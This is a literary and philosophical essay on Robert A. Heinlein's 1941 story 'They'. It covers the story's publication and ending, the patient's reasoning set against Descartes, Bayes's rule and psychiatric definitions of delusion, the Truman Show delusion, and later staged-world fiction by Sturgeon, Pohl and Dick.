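# Robert A. Heinlein's "They" (1941): the story of a man for whom the world is staged

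## The story and its publication

"They" is a short story by the American science fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein (1907–1988), first published in the April 1941 issue of the fantasy magazine *Unknown*. The main character, an unnamed patient in a mental hospital, believes that the world around him is a sham and that the people in it are performing for him alone. His doctor and his wife treat him as a sick man. On the last page the reader learns that he is right, that both of them are part of the deception, and that those behind it are about to start it over again.

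The story fills only nineteen pages in one reprint. People remember it mostly as an early and very bare version of the staged world, in which others build and act out one person's surroundings to deceive them. Film later made this idea familiar. The story's main character has to live with a problem that philosophers usually treat as an exercise.

Discussions of "They" often mention solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists or, in a weaker version, that one's own mind is the only one a person can know to exist. Black Gate's *Unknown, April 1941*, a review of the whole issue, describes the patient as believing that most other people are automatons and the rest are conspirators. Since conspirators have minds, he is not quite a solipsist in the stronger sense. His belief is closer to what philosophers call a skeptical hypothesis, which describes a way things might be in which a person's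 experience would stay the same but most of that person's ordinary beliefs would be false.

The best-known skeptical hypothesis comes from René Descartes, who set out in the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) to find something he could not doubt. He imagined a malicious demon of the greatest power and cunning, bent on deceiving him. The sky, the earth, colours and sounds would then be illusions that the demon uses as traps, and Descartes would have no hands, eyes or flesh, only the false belief that he had them. Nothing he saw or felt could reveal the demon, because the demon would supply all of it. Descartes could still be sure that he existed, because the demon could not deceive him otherwise. Justifying his belief in the sky and his own hands is much harder, and Descartes relied on a proof of God's existence to do it.

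Heinlein's deceivers have less power than Descartes's demon. They can tamper with the patient's memory, but they rely on actors and scenery to control what he sees from day to day, and the scenery can have gaps.

### From "Potemkin Village" to the anthologies

Heinlein wrote the story in June 1940, when he had been in print for less than a year. The Heinlein Archives' *They*, the catalogue entry for the manuscripts, lists six pages of notes, an incomplete typed first draft with handwritten insertions, and a couple of later drafts. It also lists an alternate title, "Potemkin Village", which alludes to Grigory Potemkin, the Russian statesman and favourite of Catherine the Great. According to legend, when Catherine toured the newly annexed south of her empire in 1787, Potemkin put up mock villages along the river so that she would see prosperity as she sailed past. Historians regard the tale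 as mostly myth or at least greatly exaggerated, but people still use the phrase for any impressive front with nothing behind it. The title suits a story about an enormous front with one spectator, but it also gives away the ending, which may be one reason it was not kept.

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, started *Unknown* in 1939 as its fantasy companion and edited both magazines. In *Evaporating Genres*, the critic Gary K. Wolfe (2002) writes that *Unknown*'s writers treated fantasy as a kind of alternative science, with strict rules of its own and little of the supernatural in the older sense. In an editorial printed in May, the month before Heinlein wrote "They", *Unknown* (1940) described its policy as making "certainties as uncertain as possible." It is hard to think of a story that follows this policy more literally than "They".

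According to Emory University's contents list, the issue ran to 162 pages, cost twenty cents and opened with "The Castle of Iron", a novella by L. Sprague de Camp and Fletcher Pratt in which psychologists use magic to travel between worlds. Elsewhere in the issue there are zombies, in two stories, and a devil with a magic rope. Theodore Sturgeon's "The Haunt" also involves a staged deception, in which a man has a friend rig an abandoned house with lights and sound to frighten a woman he wants to impress. Heinlein's story has no magic or monsters until the last page.

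"They" appeared in one of Heinlein's own hardcover collections in 1959. Gnome Press' *The Unpleasant Profession of Jonathan Hoag*, a page on that collection, lists it with other stories that Heinlein had published between 1941 and 1959. The page also quotes the novelist Alfred Bester, who advised readers to read the stories in order of date to watch the style grow "crisper and more mature." On that view "They," which dates from 1941, is apprentice work or close to it.

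Anthologists reprinted the story before the collection appeared. Pratt, whose work had also appeared in the April 1941 issue, included it in *World of Wonder* in 1951, and in 1955 it appeared in two horror anthologies, Groff Conklin's *Science Fiction Terror Tales* and Donald A. Wollheim's *Terror in the Modern Vein*. Damon Knight used it in *The Dark Side* (1965), Terry Carr used it in *The Others* (1969), and it was reprinted again in a 1978 volume under Rod Serling's name. So editors kept choosing it to frighten readers, although nobody in it is physically harmed.

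### What happens in the story

Every morning an attendant brings the patient's breakfast and wakes him from a dream. He feels that the dream held all the answers, but it fades before he can remember it. He believes the interruptions are deliberate, meant to keep him from being alone long enough to think.

Then Dr. Hayward, his physician, visits him and the two play chess. Hayward asks why he likes the game so much, and the patient replies that it is the only thing in the world in which he can "see all the factors and understand all the rules." As they play, Hayward gets him to talk about his life. The patient says other people have always tried to persuade him that he is an ordinary man. He has looked at how they live and cannot believe in it. They work to earn money to buy food to get the strength to go back to work, and everyone has always told him to do the same. He refuses to accept that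 "all this complex stage setting, all these swarms of actors" exist so that people can make stupid noises at one another. He thinks they must be there to distract him from something, but he cannot tell Hayward what.

Hayward gives a sensible reply to each of the patient's points. The blog review *They (1941) by Robert Heinlein* notes that the moves of the game follow the arguments and replies in the conversation, and that both end in stalemate. Most readers will side with the doctor at this stage. Delahoyde, in *Robert A. Heinlein*, a teaching note from Washington State University, finds in the patient all the signs of paranoid schizophrenia, including the suspicion that his doctor and wife are part of the conspiracy.

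After Hayward leaves, the patient starts his reasoning again from nothing. Delahoyde calls this a "Cartesian self-examination", and the order is close to Descartes's. The patient begins with the certainty that he exists, then turns to the reports of his senses, and takes nobody's word for anything else. He wonders whether there is anything behind the attendant's big muscles and easy temper, and why everyone is so keen for him to believe that he will die. He cannot remember ever having begun, and he decides, "I neither have a beginning nor an end." He also has one piece of physical evidence, a day when the deceivers got the weather wrong.

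His wife, Alice, comes to see him. He has already asked himself whether she is one more distraction, and she cannot bring him round.

The story now leaves the patient's point of view for the first time. The creature he knows as Alice, still in her shape, goes to a place of assembly and reports that they must break off the present "sequence" because it can no longer influence his decisions. The being in charge there is the Glaroon, which the story has not named before. It tells one subordinate to prepare to graft a chosen set of memories onto the patient, and reprimands another for the blunder with the weather, the main reason the sequence went bad. They forecast that the patient will tend to escape within two days unless they intervene. Somebody remarks that the work would be simpler if they understood his motives. The Glaroon replies sourly that it has often thought so while playing Dr.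 Hayward, but that if they understood his motives they would be part of him. It reminds them of a Treaty and adds that the patient almost remembered.

The creature that played Alice then asks whether the patient could have the Taj Mahal next time, because for some reason he values it. The Glaroon accuses it of becoming assimilated and promises only to consider the request. The crew has already taken down New York City and Harvard University, and the final orders are to steer the patient away from both until the sequence ends.

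Short summaries tend to describe this scene imprecisely. The blog reviewer, for instance, writes that an alien race will wipe the patient's mind for another attempt. The deceivers do plan another attempt, but Heinlein never calls them aliens, and the Glaroon's order is to put memories in. The talk of a "next sequence" also makes it likely that the life the patient remembers was itself at least partly implanted, although Heinlein does not say so explicitly.

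### The last page and the quarrel over it

The reader learns from this scene what the patient has been trying to find out, but the patient does not. He is still in his room with a correct theory that he cannot prove, and soon he will have new memories and probably no theory. The earlier chess game is nastier on rereading. The patient likes chess because nobody can hide the rules from him, but his opponent is the Glaroon, who runs the deception and hides the rules of everything else. The patient has been explaining his suspicions to the Glaroon in detail.

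The Heinlein Society's *The Claustrophobic Tragedies* (2001) records a readers' discussion of this story and two of Heinlein's time-travel stories. It points out that the patient has no name, while other characters have false ones. Hayward is the Glaroon in disguise, and Alice is an operative. The opening note describes the story as a tragedy whose hero needs no name because he is the only one inside his own skull.

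The ending does not explain, however, who made the Treaty or with whom, what the patient was before all this, or why it is worth building cities to keep him from remembering. Wolfe compares the Glaroon's supervision to a scientific experiment or a military observation, and the blog reviewer thinks of laboratory animals. The opening note in the Heinlein Society's discussion suggests a game among god-like beings, as in the Book of Job, and raises the possibility that the patient is playing with the Glaroon. The experiment seems the weakest of these guesses, because an experimenter wants to understand the subject and the Glaroon treats understanding the patient as a danger. The talk of escape sounds more like a prison, but that is also a guess. Heinlein brought the Glaroon back briefly in his novel *Job: A Comedy of Justice* (1984) without answering these questions.

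Wolfe points out that writers for *Unknown* often set up a fantasy and then resolved it, sometimes clumsily, as the work of aliens who meddle in human affairs. In "They", Heinlein comes close to doing the same, but he never says in science-fictional terms who or what the Glaroon is or what it wants. In Wolfe's view, only this missing explanation seems to make the story a fantasy. If so, a reader can turn it into science fiction by supplying the explanation, as the blog reviewer does, without comment, by writing "alien race".

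The same reviewer's more serious complaint is that Heinlein should have stopped a page earlier. The story is tense while the reader cannot tell whether the patient is mad, and the reviewer says this tension is "destroyed by pulling back the curtain." That leaves only a stock scare, which the reviewer suspects Heinlein tacked on to please an editor. The complaint has some merit, because the last page removes the uncertainty that Black Gate's reviewer praises, in which one first dismisses the patient and then starts to wonder as he makes his case.

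Jane, a member of the Heinlein Society's group, read the story differently. She argues that Heinlein lulls readers into thinking the man is insane, because they can explain away each of his thoughts, and that the truth then comes as a shock, too late to be of use. She also finds that this shock makes the story very different on a second or third reading. On her account, the story never had much ambiguity to destroy, because readers had already wrongly agreed with the doctor that the man was insane.

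Which of them is right depends partly on how much the reader doubts the doctor by the time Alice leaves. But the suspicion that the ending was an afterthought looks weak, because the patient remembers the weather blunder before the Glaroon complains of it, and a title like "Potemkin Village" suggests a real front with real builders. Some uncertainty remains after the last page, since Jane finishes the story demanding to know who the man is, what the Treaty is and why Heinlein never wrote a sequel.

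Heinlein's ending does lose something, however, by settling whether the patient is ill. An open ending would have let readers go on arguing about that. They can still argue about whether a man in a locked room was justified in being so sure, when his only evidence was a lost dream and one odd day of weather.

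## The patient's reasoning, and whether it justifies his belief

The patient never lays out his whole case in one go. Some of it comes out over the chessboard with Hayward and some of it later, when he is alone. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Ordinary life is too pointless to be the real purpose of so large and complicated a world.
2. His own existence is certain.
3. His continuity seems to him almost as certain, so what people tell him about his birth and his coming death must be lies.
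4. Nobody would go to so much trouble to deceive a person who did not matter, so he must matter a great deal.
5. He once caught the stage unprepared, when it was raining on one side of his house and sunny on the other.

Only the weather is something that another person could have checked. The rest depends on how life looks or feels to him.

### Pointless work and a life with no beginning

The patient complains that people work to buy food to get the strength to work, as plenty of sane people have. His mistake is to treat this as evidence that the world is staged. A world can be large and futile without anybody having built it, and animals normally eat to get the strength to find more food. His complaint also leaves out a good deal of life. The critics Alexei and Cory Panshin, in *Reading Heinlein Subjectively* (1973), quote his inventory of the "enormous plant" around him, which includes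 libraries, roller coasters and saxophones, things people don't need in order to keep working and eating.

The Panshins read the speech as a sign of Heinlein's own disillusion. They say he had written several stories about dedicated men holding a fragile society together, found no lasting solution, and then began to look beyond society for answers, in "They" and other stories. The dates fit this badly, since he wrote "They" in June 1940 and most of the stories the Panshins put before it appeared later. But they may well be right about the mood. If so, the speech criticizes how people live, and that criticism can be fair even if the people aren't actors. The patient's standard also counts against his own explanation, because the life of a crew that puts up New York to keep one man occupied and then takes it down again would also be too silly to be real.

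His own existence is a better starting point, but it barely supports his belief, because he would exist in an ordinary world as surely as in a staged one. Descartes claimed to be certain of his existence only for as long as he was thinking. The patient goes much further, adding "the emotionally convincing certainty of my own continuity" and concluding that nothing can create or destroy self-awareness.

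The phrase "emotionally convincing" is honest, but the argument fails because it relies on that feeling. Nobody remembers beginning to exist, including people whose birth had witnesses. Jane, the reader in the Heinlein Society's discussion who wanted a sequel, liked this passage and wrote "Hey, I'm immortal too!" because she cannot remember a time before she existed either.

A character in "Elsewhen", another 1941 Heinlein story, claims that no man can believe in his own death. In *The Heinlein Individual*, a chapter of his book on Heinlein, Alexei Panshin doubts that this is true of everyone but suspects that it was true of Heinlein. If the character is right, mortal people would feel immortal too, so the patient could not tell from the feeling whether he was immortal.

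The last page confirms that he is being deceived, but it also makes his trust in his feeling of continuity look less justified. The crew is about to graft new memories onto him, and afterwards he will presumably feel just as continuous, even though somebody else has chosen his past.

### Why would anyone bother?

The patient next asks why his enemies bother with anything more than a cell and a strait jacket, according to the blog review *They (1941) by Robert Heinlein*. He concludes that they dare not let him suspect who he really is, however difficult and complicated the fraud has to be.

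This argument has some force, but only for someone who already accepts that there is a fraud. If a man knew that thousands of people were putting on an act for him, he could reasonably infer that somebody badly wanted something from him, but not what it was. They might be guarding a dangerous prisoner, running an experiment, or entertaining an audience, and in the last case he might be an ordinary person.

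The inference also gives no support to the claim that the fraud exists, and if anything the fraud's elaborateness counts against that claim. A plot that needs a false wife, a false doctor, false cities and false weather all to work at once is less likely at the outset than a plot that needs only one of them. The patient should therefore have asked for better evidence instead of treating the scheme's size as a reason to believe in it.

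The idea has an obvious appeal for the patient. In *1941*, another chapter of the same book, Panshin admits that he is not sure why horror anthologists like the story so much. He finds the patient's situation uncomfortable but also oddly reassuring. The man has a purpose and is important, which is more than most people can be certain of. He is in no danger of physical harm and, as Panshin puts it, suffers "only from being distracted."

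The last part seems too cheerful, since the patient is locked up, his marriage is a fraud, and he is about to lose even his correct suspicion. But Panshin is surely right that the belief offers him something. He finds ordinary life meaningless, and now he thinks the entire world exists on his account. SF Encyclopedia's *Paranoia*, an entry on the theme in science fiction, quotes a definition of the condition as systematic delusions "as of grandeur or, especially, persecution". The patient's theory supplies both, because he must be very important to be persecuted on this scale.

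A flattering belief may still be true, but the person who holds it has reason to check the argument again, because he was probably easy to persuade the first time.

### How much the weather should move him

The weather is the patient's strongest evidence. Delahoyde mentions that he also recalls moments of realization, but this is the only specific occasion when he caught the deceivers out, and a mistake in the scenery is the sort of thing a staged world might produce. How much should it strengthen his belief?

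Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives a way to work this out. In its simplest form it uses odds. Take the odds that the hypothesis is true before the evidence arrives, and multiply them by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds before × how many times likelier = odds after

The numbers that follow are invented, to show how the rule works. Suppose that before the incident the odds that the patient's world was staged were 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that the sight of rain on one side of the house and sun on the other is ten times likelier in a staged world than in an ordinary one. Then:

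1/1,000,000 × 10 = 1/100,000

So the patient should consider the idea ten times more likely than he did before, but still almost certainly false. He would need six observations of this strength to reach even odds, since six factors of ten make a million. The observations would also have to be independent, so six memories of the same confusing afternoon would not be enough.

A figure as low as ten is reasonable because the sight could have had an ordinary cause. The edge of a shower could have fallen across the house, the rain could have stopped while he walked from one window to another, or he could have misremembered it years afterwards. The sight is also fairly unlikely even if he is right, since competent deceivers would seldom make such a mistake. Someone who thinks the contrast was too sharp for any of these explanations could put the figure at 1,000, but the odds that he is right would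 still be only 1 to 1,000.

The calculation also covers only one day. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the patient would notice a slip on one day in 1,000 in a staged world, and that in an ordinary world he would see something that only looked like a slip on one day in 10,000. The sight is still ten times as likely on any given day if the world is staged. But over 10,000 days, or about twenty-seven years, he should have noticed around ten slips in a staged world and seen about one odd thing in an ordinary world. He has seen one, and on these figures that record favours the ordinary world by about 800 to 1. He can answer that his deceivers are more careful than that, but then the sight is no longer ten times as likely in a staged world, and the incident is much weaker evidence for one.

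None of this would persuade the patient, because he does not start from one in a million. If the rest of his case had already brought him to odds of 1 to 10, the same sight would bring him to even odds. His real disagreement with Hayward is therefore about the starting odds, and he bases his on the pointlessness of work, a feeling of having no beginning, and an argument for the fraud that already assumes it.

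### Why nobody can talk him out of it

Hayward and Alice both try to bring the patient back to the ordinary view, but neither can succeed, and the same rule shows why. Alice will tell him that she loves him and that there is no plot whether she is his wife and he is ill, or she is an operative doing her job. Her words are about equally likely either way, so they multiply the odds by about one and leave them roughly where they were, however often she repeats them.

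Reassurance normally works because the person giving it would say something else if the facts were different. A doctor who says a lump is harmless is worth listening to because she would have said so if it were dangerous. Under the patient's theory, nobody he could ask would tell him if the world were staged.

That much is reasonable, given his theory. He goes wrong when he counts the reassurance as evidence for it. In the blog reviewer's retelling, he treats the telling of the lies as a fact in itself, and their complexity as a sign of how badly the others want to keep the truth from him. But he would hear the same words whether or not the theory were true, so they neither support nor refute it. If he thinks Alice's denial confirms the plot, he should accept that an admission from her would count against it, which he obviously would not.

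Evidence that the deceivers would find hard to arrange could count against his belief. They have a limited crew and their scenery has gaps, so a free man could turn up unannounced in towns picked at random, or keep a record of the view from every window. If a hundred such checks revealed no slip, that ought to make him doubt his belief. The patient cannot make these checks because he is in a hospital, which is where he would be if he were ill and also a sensible place for the Glaroon to put him.

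### Is he a solipsist?

Panshin sees solipsism as the core of "They" and thinks the story stands apart because the patient's solipsism is *justified*. On his reading, the patient, unlike the many solipsists before him, really is a point around which "all the universe revolves."

The deceivers are again a problem for reading the patient as a solipsist, since he does not think he invented them. Phebe, a participant in the Heinlein Society's discussion, makes the same objection and quotes the patient's line that "you have set thousands of others around me whose faces are blank." Like a solipsist, he doubts that there is anyone behind those faces, but he is complaining to a "you" whom he holds responsible.

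The Heinlein Society's *Heinlein and Mysticism* (2013), an essay for the same readers' group, instead traces much of what people call solipsism in Heinlein to Ralph Waldo Emerson's doctrine of the Over-Soul, a single reality outside time in which all people are parts of one whole and their separateness is an illusion. The essay describes the patient's lost dreams as communion with others of his own kind, whom he cannot find while he is awake. If he has a kind, he is not the only mind there is. The Glaroon's remark that understanding the patient's motives would mean becoming part of him also fits the idea of minds that can merge. The Treaty fits it less well, since a treaty needs at least two parties.

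Panshin seems to conflate two claims, that the patient is the only mind and that he is the centre of everything. The story supports something like the second. When Panshin calls the solipsism justified, he means that it turns out to be true, which is not what philosophers normally mean by the word.

### Whether a true belief can be a delusion

A person can be right without being justified. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be correct has a true belief but no good reason for it. The patient is in a slightly better position because his evidence is connected to the truth, since the deceivers did get the weather wrong and he saw it. But a man in an ordinary world who saw the edge of a shower could have the same memory, give his doctor the same speech, and be just as sure. So the weather gave the patient a reason to wonder whether his world was staged, but it didn't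 justify his certainty.

Whether he is also deluded depends on the definition. The glossary of the DSM-IV, the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual, defined a delusion as a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality. By that definition, his belief in the plot against him is not a delusion, however badly he reasons, because it is true. A doctor also could not be certain of the diagnosis without first establishing that the world was not staged, though in practice few doctors would see a need to do so.

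The main text of the DSM-5, published in 2013, instead describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." This definition depends on how the person holds the belief and does not require it to be false, though the manual's glossary still calls a delusion "a false belief". The German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had argued for something similar in his *General Psychopathology*. His example was a man with a delusion of jealousy, who remains deluded even if his wife is unfaithful, because he has not found out about an affair and would have believed in one anyway.

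The wording that leaves out falsity seems the better of the two, because doctors can observe how a patient treats evidence but often cannot observe the truth. It is hard to apply to "They", though. The patient re-examines his belief from the beginning, which many healthy people don't do with theirs, and since his theory predicts nearly everything that happens to him, it is hard to say what evidence would conflict with it. If the test is whether anything could have changed his mind, he probably fails it. The Heinlein Society's readers disagreed about him. Phebe took him for a classic paranoid schizophrenic, with the twist that it is all true, while another participant, Bill, never had the impression that he was insane.

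### The Truman Show delusion

Psychiatrists have met real people who share the patient's belief. Joel Gold, a psychiatrist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, and his brother Ian, a philosopher of psychiatry at McGill University, named the condition the Truman Show delusion, after the 1998 film about a man whose whole life is a television programme. Joel Gold first saw it in five patients, three of whom compared their experience to the film. The brothers have since been in touch with more than a hundred people who have it, and reported cases number several hundred. The Golds regard it as a variety of the persecutory and grandiose delusions that psychiatrists already know. They do not propose it as a new diagnosis, and it is not an official one.

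People with the delusion typically believe that cameras are following them, that their family and friends are playing parts, and that a large audience is watching. One of Gold's patients, an army veteran, said that everyone he knew was an actor in a script whose entire purpose was to make him the focus of the world's attention. He planned to climb the Statue of Liberty, believing this would release him from the show. Another man went to a federal building in Manhattan to ask for asylum from his show. A third travelled to New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to make sure that they were not a twist in the plot. His trip was a test of his belief, and the evidence he went to check would have been hard to fake.

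In 2008 the psychiatrist Paolo Fusar-Poli and colleagues in London described a man with a similar belief, who felt that the world had changed in some way that other people knew about and concluded that he was living on a film set. They reported that such complaints are very common in people who may be in the early phase of schizophrenia, and suggested that the idea of a film set comes later, when the person tries to explain the feeling of change. Heinlein's patient looks much the same from outside. He has felt for most of his life that something is wrong with the world, and his theory of a plot makes sense of that feeling.

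These beliefs can be dangerous, even if it is comforting to feel important. In January 2023 a Montreal filmmaker with schizophrenia killed his mother. He thought that his life was like *The Truman Show* and that she was not really his mother. A court found him not criminally responsible. Heinlein's patient also decides that the woman closest to him is an impostor, but readers forgive him because Heinlein shows her reporting to the Glaroon.

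The details of such delusions change with the times. The psychiatrist Joseph Weiner has said that patients in the 1940s talked about radio waves controlling their brains, while later patients complain of implanted computer chips. Heinlein's patient, in 1941, describes his suspicions in terms of the theatre, with a stage setting and swarms of actors. Gold's veteran also believed there were actors around him, and he thought millions of people were watching.

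## Earlier and later stories of staged worlds

A staged world is easy to think of, and several writers seem to have thought of one independently, so it is risky to call "They" the source of later stories. There is proof of a link for one novel, whose narrator talks about Heinlein's story, but most of the others only resemble it. Some resemblances follow from the idea itself. For instance, anyone who invents a fake outdoors has to give it weather, and weather is an obvious thing for the fakers to get wrong.

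### Before 1941

The alternate title "Potemkin Village" links "They" to an earlier legend about a statesman's deception, not to a story Heinlein could have been reworking. He does not seem to have acknowledged any literary source. If he had one, the six pages of notes in the Heinlein Archives would be the obvious place to look.

The earlier story closest to "They" in spirit is *The Mysterious Stranger*, which Mark Twain left unfinished in several versions. Twain's literary executor, Albert Bigelow Paine, published one version in 1916, six years after Twain's death, with an ending taken from another. The narrator is Theodor, a boy in an Austrian village in 1590, who befriends an angel called Satan. In the last chapter Satan tells him that God, the universe and the human race are all a dream, and that "Nothing exists but you." In a comment on *Ultimate Egoists* (2018), a Crooked Timber blog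 discussion of solipsists, James Grimmer said he had read the book at fifteen or sixteen. He remembered the idea that life could not be as it is unless it came from one's own limited, selfish and stupid brain.

Satan's reasoning is close to the patient's. He is surprised that Theodor never suspected the truth, since the world is so "frankly and hysterically insane," as dreams are. Heinlein's patient also starts from the world's insanity, but he decides that insanity so enormous and complex "had to be planned." Satan concludes that nobody else exists, and the patient concludes that a large staff is staging the world. Theodor fares better, because Satan tells him the truth and urges him to dream better dreams, while the patient is about to lose the truth he has worked out for himself.

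Heinlein admired Twain and, like him, grew up in Missouri, so he could easily have read the book. Apart from that opportunity, the only evidence that Twain was a source is the resemblance between the two works.

### Heinlein's own returns to the idea

Heinlein soon returned to staged worlds, but under pseudonyms. Panshin, in *Time Enough for Love, Part II*, counts eight major stories that Heinlein published in 1941 and 1942 outside his Future History, the linked series he was known for. Only "They" carried his own name, so few readers at the time could have known that one man wrote all eight.

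Panshin also thinks the patient is in the same situation as the hero of "Universe", a Future History story from May 1941. Its characters live in a starship so big that they take it for the whole universe, and they treat the man who says otherwise as a heretic. The two situations seem less alike than Panshin suggests, because the people on the ship have simply forgotten where they are, and nobody built it to fool them.

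In *Beyond This Horizon* (1942), a man briefly believes that he staged the world himself. Hamilton Felix, the product of generations of selective breeding, refuses to have children until somebody can tell him why the human race should go on. The patient in "They" has nearly the same complaint, but Hamilton's society does not lock him up for it and eventually agrees to pay for research into the question. Partway through the book, gas knocks Hamilton out during a gunfight, and he seems to wake up outside his own life. He remembers it as a game he invented, in which he played all the parts. The rule was that "You locked up your memory, and promised not to look". Some of the pieces had to be automatic, as the patient suspects most people are. Hamilton then wakes in hospital and forgets all this, much as the patient loses his dream every morning.

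The Glaroon's crew treats the patient's remembering as an emergency, whereas remembering would simply have ended Hamilton's game. This counts against reading "They" as the same kind of game, in which the patient agreed to forget and the Treaty sets the rules. The Heinlein Society's note on the story describes "They" as the counter-proposition to the game. In the game other people are the illusion, whereas in "They" somebody else is real and has imposed the illusion on the patient.

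"The Unpleasant Profession of Jonathan Hoag" appeared in October 1942 in the same magazine, by then renamed *Unknown Worlds*. Hoag cannot remember what he does all day, and he keeps finding what looks like dried blood under his fingernails. He hires Ted and Cynthia Randall, who are married detectives, to follow him. The world turns out to be a student's work of art, and Hoag is a critic who judges it from inside while living as a man. Like the patient, he is more than human and has forgotten it, but his forgetting is part of his work, and he gets his memory back. The deception also has an ordinary reason, and it isn't aimed at any one person, since everybody lives inside the student's picture.

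Near the end, as the Randalls are driving away, they wind down a window and see only a pulsing, luminous mist, though everything still looks normal through the other windows. Whether or not Heinlein meant it, the scene echoes the patient's experience with the weather in "They", where two views from one place also disagree, but here a passing shower couldn't explain the difference.

In *1942*, a chapter of his book on Heinlein, Panshin counts the novella among his favourites from the magazine but finds many flaws in its logic. He asks, for example, why the Sons of the Bird, creatures the student should have painted out, persecute the harmless Randalls instead of Hoag, their real enemy. His complaint supports the way "They" ends. Readers can find fault with the world of "Hoag" because Heinlein explains it, but he never gives the Glaroon's reasons, so there is no explanation to fault.

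Heinlein's "'All You Zombies—'" (1959) has no stagers. Its narrator is a time traveller, born a girl named Jane, who through a sex change and several trips into the past becomes both of his own parents. The patient in "They" says that he "may be a closed curve", and the later narrator's family tree is one. According to the Heinlein Society, Heinlein wrote "'All You Zombies—'" in a single day.

The story ends with the narrator alone in bed, asking where "all you zombies" came from and deciding that nobody else is there. Panshin, in *Time Enough for Love, Part IV*, says that nothing in the story is real except this character. The plot doesn't support this, because surgeons perform the operation and the narrator has colleagues in a time-travelling police corps. He has good reason to feel that he is the only person there is, but other people do exist in his world. Unlike the patient, who resents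 the crowd around him, the narrator longs for company, and his last words to the people he has just decided do not exist are "I miss you dreadfully!"

Only *Job: A Comedy of Justice* (1984) refers to "They" explicitly, by briefly bringing back the Glaroon. Heinlein may or may not have had "They" in mind in the other stories. The hero of *Job* and the woman he loves keep finding themselves in a new version of the world, usually with money that nobody there will accept. They eventually learn that, as in the Bible, God has let someone put a good man to the test. An authority above God can hear a complaint, and the couple end up together and comfortable. "They" has a Treaty, but the patient doesn't know about it and has nobody to complain to.

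### Other writers

The one documented case of "They" influencing another author is *Now and on Earth* (1942), the first novel by Jim Thompson, who later became known for his crime fiction. The novel is not a staged-world story. Its narrator, James Dillon, works in an aircraft factory in wartime San Diego, discusses "They" at length, and keeps returning to it as a metaphor for his own life. San Diego Reader's *Writer Jim Thompson* traces the novel partly to Thompson's own twelve-hour days at Ryan Aeronautical. Someone working those shifts could recognize the patient's complaint about work without believing in a conspiracy.

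Theodore Sturgeon's "Yesterday Was Monday" came out in *Unknown* in June 1941, two months after "They", which at first makes it look like an even faster response. Harry Wright goes to bed on Monday and wakes up in a Wednesday that workmen are still building. ITTDB's *Theodore Sturgeon*, an entry in a database of time-travel fiction, quotes a complaint that the weather makers left the air on this set .006 of one percent short of moisture. The Glaroon's crew in "They" makes a much larger mistake, getting one whole side of a house wrong.

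The dates make it unlikely that Sturgeon borrowed from Heinlein. Panshin estimates that a story usually took at least six months or so to get from writing to publication, and "They" took ten. Unless Sturgeon and the magazine were both unusually quick, he had finished his story before he could have read Heinlein's in print. Campbell bought both stories and might have passed the idea along, but that is a guess. Sturgeon also used the idea differently. Franson's review, *Yesterday Was Monday* (2011), reads the story's premise as a refutation of the way time seems to pass. Each day is a separate set, and everybody is an actor without knowing it. Harry has simply wandered backstage, and nobody built the sets to deceive him.

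Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955) is much closer in plot. Guy Burckhardt wakes every morning from a nightmare about an explosion, and the date is always June 15. A real explosion killed him and the rest of his town. An advertising man has rebuilt the town in miniature and filled it with tiny robots that carry the minds of the dead. He tests sales campaigns on them and wipes their memories every night. Burckhardt finds out only because the wipe misses him on a night he spends hidden in his cellar, and by the next morning he has forgotten what he learned.

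The repeated fresh start is very like the Glaroon's "sequences", and Pohl may well have read "They", since he was editing science fiction magazines when it appeared. No acknowledgement from him is well known, though, so this too is only a resemblance. Pohl's deceiver also has a very different motive, which is to sell freezers.

In "Shell Game" (1954), Philip K. Dick explored how far people can rely on what others tell them. A group of people stranded on an alien planet believe that enemies are constantly attacking them. They find the ship that brought them and learn from its tapes that they were mental patients on their way to a hospital. Some of them explain the tapes away. One compares the group to a set of rulers that are all twelve inches long or all thirteen, so comparing them with one another can't show which. Heinlein's patient distrusts the people around him because they may be lying,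 but Dick's characters can't rely on one another to tell what is real even though they are sincere and largely share the same belief.

*Time Out of Joint* (1959), one of Dick's early novels, is the closest of his books to "They". Ragle Gumm lives in a 1950s suburb and keeps winning a newspaper contest called "Where Will The Little Green Man Be Next?" HILOBROW's *Best 1959 Adventures (9)* (2019) explains that the year may really be 1998, and that his answers may be telling Earth's defences where rebels on the Moon will strike. Both turn out to be true in the novel. HILOBROW's *SEMIOPUNK (9)* reports that the publisher sold the book as a "novel of menace". The horror anthologists had been presenting "They" in roughly the same way.

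According to Hektoen International (2023), a journal of medical humanities, Gumm believes his family and friends are paid actors. But his brother-in-law is not acting. He is as badly fooled as Gumm, and has the book's best-known moment of doubt when he reaches for a bathroom light cord that was never there.

In a 1981 interview quoted in HILOBROW's *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (52)* (2016), Dick said that moment had happened to him and had caused him to write the book. It reminded him of the implanted memories in A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, and he added that a lot of his work was "the result of taking Van Vogt seriously". So he credited van Vogt with the detail that would otherwise best suggest a debt to "They". Dick was fond of Heinlein, who had once lent him money for a tax bill, and he may have known the story. No comment by him on it is well known, though one could still turn up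 in his many interviews.

The link to *The Truman Show* (1998) is weaker still. HILOBROW calls Dick's novel "obviously an influence" on the film but cites nothing from the filmmakers to support this, and neither the writer, Andrew Niccol, nor the director, Peter Weir, has made a well-known remark about "They". The evidence people have is the film itself. Truman Burbank has lived since birth in a town under an enormous dome, where hidden cameras broadcast his life and everyone he knows is an actor. One evening on the beach, rain falls only on him and follows him when he moves.

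That scene very closely resembles the patient's rain and sunshine, but the resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing because Sturgeon also thought of faulty weather, apparently independently of Heinlein. The films now also influence how people describe the story. Delahoyde, for instance, writes that the patient caught the deceivers "messing up the matrix".

### "They" beside *Time Out of Joint* and *The Truman Show*

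| | "They" (1941) | *Time Out of Joint* (1959) | *The Truman Show* (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | An unnamed patient | Ragle Gumm, and neighbours with false memories | Truman Burbank |
| Who stages the world | The Glaroon and its crew | Earth's government | A television producer and his company |
| Why | To keep him from remembering; no further reason given | To keep him predicting missile strikes after he had decided to change sides | To make a popular programme |
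| What gives it away | Rain on one side of the house only | A missing light cord, objects that vanish, a magazine with his face on it | A falling studio lamp, rain on him alone, crew talk on his car radio |
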